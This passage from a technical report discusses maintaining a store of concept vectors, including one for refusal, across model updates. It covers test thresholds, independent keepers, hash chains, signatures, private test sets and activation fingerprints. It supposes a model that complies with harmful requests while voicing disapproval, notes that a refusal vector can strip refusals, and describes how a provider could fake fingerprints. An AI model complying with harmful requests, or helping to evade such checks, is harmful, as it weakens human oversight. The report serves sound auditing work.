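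They connect version 2 to the store using the store's attachment method. For entries with a recipe, they also extract a new vector from version 2, so each of these entries has two candidates, the old vector and the new one.

**Rerun the tests.** Here an entry has to pass three:

- its readings separate labelled examples with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- swapping its reading between 1,000 pairs of prompts changes the answer as predicted about as often as in version 1, with the whole 90% interval for the difference inside 3 percentage points
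- steering with it costs at most 2 points more accuracy in mathematics than before

The managers keep an entry if the old vector and description pass. They revise it if only a new vector or a new description passes, and retire it if nothing does.

| Entry | AUROC, old vector | AUROC, new vector | Successful swaps, version 1 and version 2 | Extra loss in mathematics | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
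| French | 0.99 | 0.99 | 94%, 93% | 0.2 points | Keep |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.98 | 88%, 87% (new vector) | 0.9 points | Revise |
| Supreme Court citations | 0.62 | 0.66 | 70%, 12% | Not tested | Retire |

For French and refusal, suppose the two versions gave different results on 6% of the pairs. The interval then extends about 1.3 points on either side of the 1-point drop and stays inside the margin. With only 100 pairs, it would extend about 4 points on either side, and the right decision would be to suspend the entry and collect more data.

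Revising an entry creates a new version and leaves the old one in place, since people may still need it to interpret readings from model version 1. The status of a retired entry should be "no working vector found in version 2", not "absent".

The managers also have to look for concepts that version 2 has gained, because rerunning the tests for existing entries can't reveal a missing entry. In a required store, revising or retiring an entry changes the model's own behaviour, so the whole model has to be tested again.

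### What separate governance adds

A developer that runs this procedure alone writes the definitions, chooses the tests and grades its own model. Suppose version 2 of the model often complies with harmful requests after expressing disapproval. The refusal entry, defined as "about to decline a request", should then fail its tests. If the developer redefines it as "disapproves of the request", the entry passes and the store shows no loss. An honest developer could make this change, because the new wording may seem like an ordinary correction.

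The store's keeper should therefore have authority over names and definitions. A new meaning would require a new entry, and the old entry would be recorded as failed. The keeper also needs access to the network's activations, or a trusted tester who has it, because a reading cannot be tested from text alone.

Finally, the keeper needs notice of every change to the weights, including small fine-tunes and compressed copies, and of changes to the serving software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time. An entry tested on the reference version might not describe what those companies' customers were using.

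Existing software already handles part of the record-keeping. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system for managing the documents that AI agents consult. Each version of a document carries a hash that depends on the previous one:

$$c_n = \text{SHA-256}\big(c_{n-1} : h_n : n : \text{editor}_n : \text{time}_n\big),$$

where $h_n$ is the hash of the version's content. If someone alters the third version of a definition, $h_3$ changes, so $c_3$ no longer matches and neither does anything after it. The system also takes a checkpoint at every publication, which lists the current version and hash of every document. An auditor could use one to reconstruct exactly what a store contained on the day of a test.

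ContextNest also has a "governed" mode, in which nobody can approve a version they wrote, even if they can approve other people's. The default mode approves everything automatically. For a concept store, the person who extracted a vector could write its description, and someone outside the team releasing the model could approve it. The software only checks that the two accounts differ, so the organisation has to ensure that the people behind them are independent.

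The experiments in the paper are modest. On 30 questions designed to tempt a system into using outdated documents, ContextNest's selection led to 97% acceptable answers and keyword search to 90% to 93%, which amounts to a difference of one or two questions. The other experiment is more relevant to a store with thousands of entries. When Sulpovar and colleagues repeated identical queries, a common kind of similarity search returned varying sets of documents for 80% of them, while selection by exact labels always returned the same set. An audit should therefore refer to entries by number and version. (The first author's company develops the software.)

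ContextNest governs documents and has no access to activations. It could show that an auditor read version 4 of the refusal entry and who had approved that version, but it could not show that $r$ measures refusal.

### Signing and independent re-extraction

Anyone who can write to a store can tamper with it, so its users need a way to check where its contents came from. Hash chains help only if someone outside keeps a copy of the latest hash, because computing SHA-256 requires no secret and anyone who controls every file could rebuild the whole chain. The keeper can address this by digitally signing each checkpoint with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keeper approved those exact files. If the developer also signed the weight hash and the tester signed the results, the signatures would show who vouched for each.

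A signature can be valid even if the entry it covers is false, so to check that an entry is true of the model, another team has to extract it again from weights with the recorded hash. The team should use its own prompts and, where possible, its own code, since shared code can contain a shared fault. Repeating this for every entry after every update would be a lot of work. The keeper could instead choose a random sample, plus all the entries that people rely on for safety, and announce the choice only after the developer has submitted the store.

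### Confidentiality and closed models

Some of a store's contents should stay private. Its examples may include dangerous requests or text from real users, and a write direction for refusal can also help someone remove refusals from an open model. Tests lose their value if the developer can train on them. Activations need the same care as text, since they can reveal its content. Neuronpedia saves the new activations from its users' searches and steering so that pages load faster. That is reasonable for public research but unsuitable for confidential prompts.

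The keeper can publish the hash of a private test set in advance and show the set only to testers. Anyone allowed to see the set can later confirm that nobody changed the questions. The keeper should add a long random string before hashing so that an outsider can't guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.

The public can't obtain a closed model's activations, so outsiders can't reproduce any of the readings. A trusted tester could run the extraction on the developer's machines and publish the results with the hash of the model's weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it lets several testers confirm that they examined the same model. If they work independently, they can check all three standards among themselves, and everyone else has to rely on their reports.

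Karvonen and colleagues offer a partial way to check whether customers get the model that the testers examined. While serving a request, the provider multiplies some activations by a fixed random matrix, which compresses them into a short fingerprint. The tester runs the same tokens through a trusted copy of the model and compares fingerprints. Ordinary rounding differences would make an exact comparison fail, so the tester first measures how much fingerprints vary across acceptable hardware. Using two output tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original.

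This test requires the model's weights, so it suits someone with inside access rather than the general public. Accepting more kinds of hardware widens the tolerance, which makes small changes harder to detect. The fingerprints show only that the activations fit the text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text by another method and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let outsiders verify a computation without seeing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, proving one reading for each of the refusal entry's 64 prompts would take about two days, even if each reading took no longer to prove than a single token.
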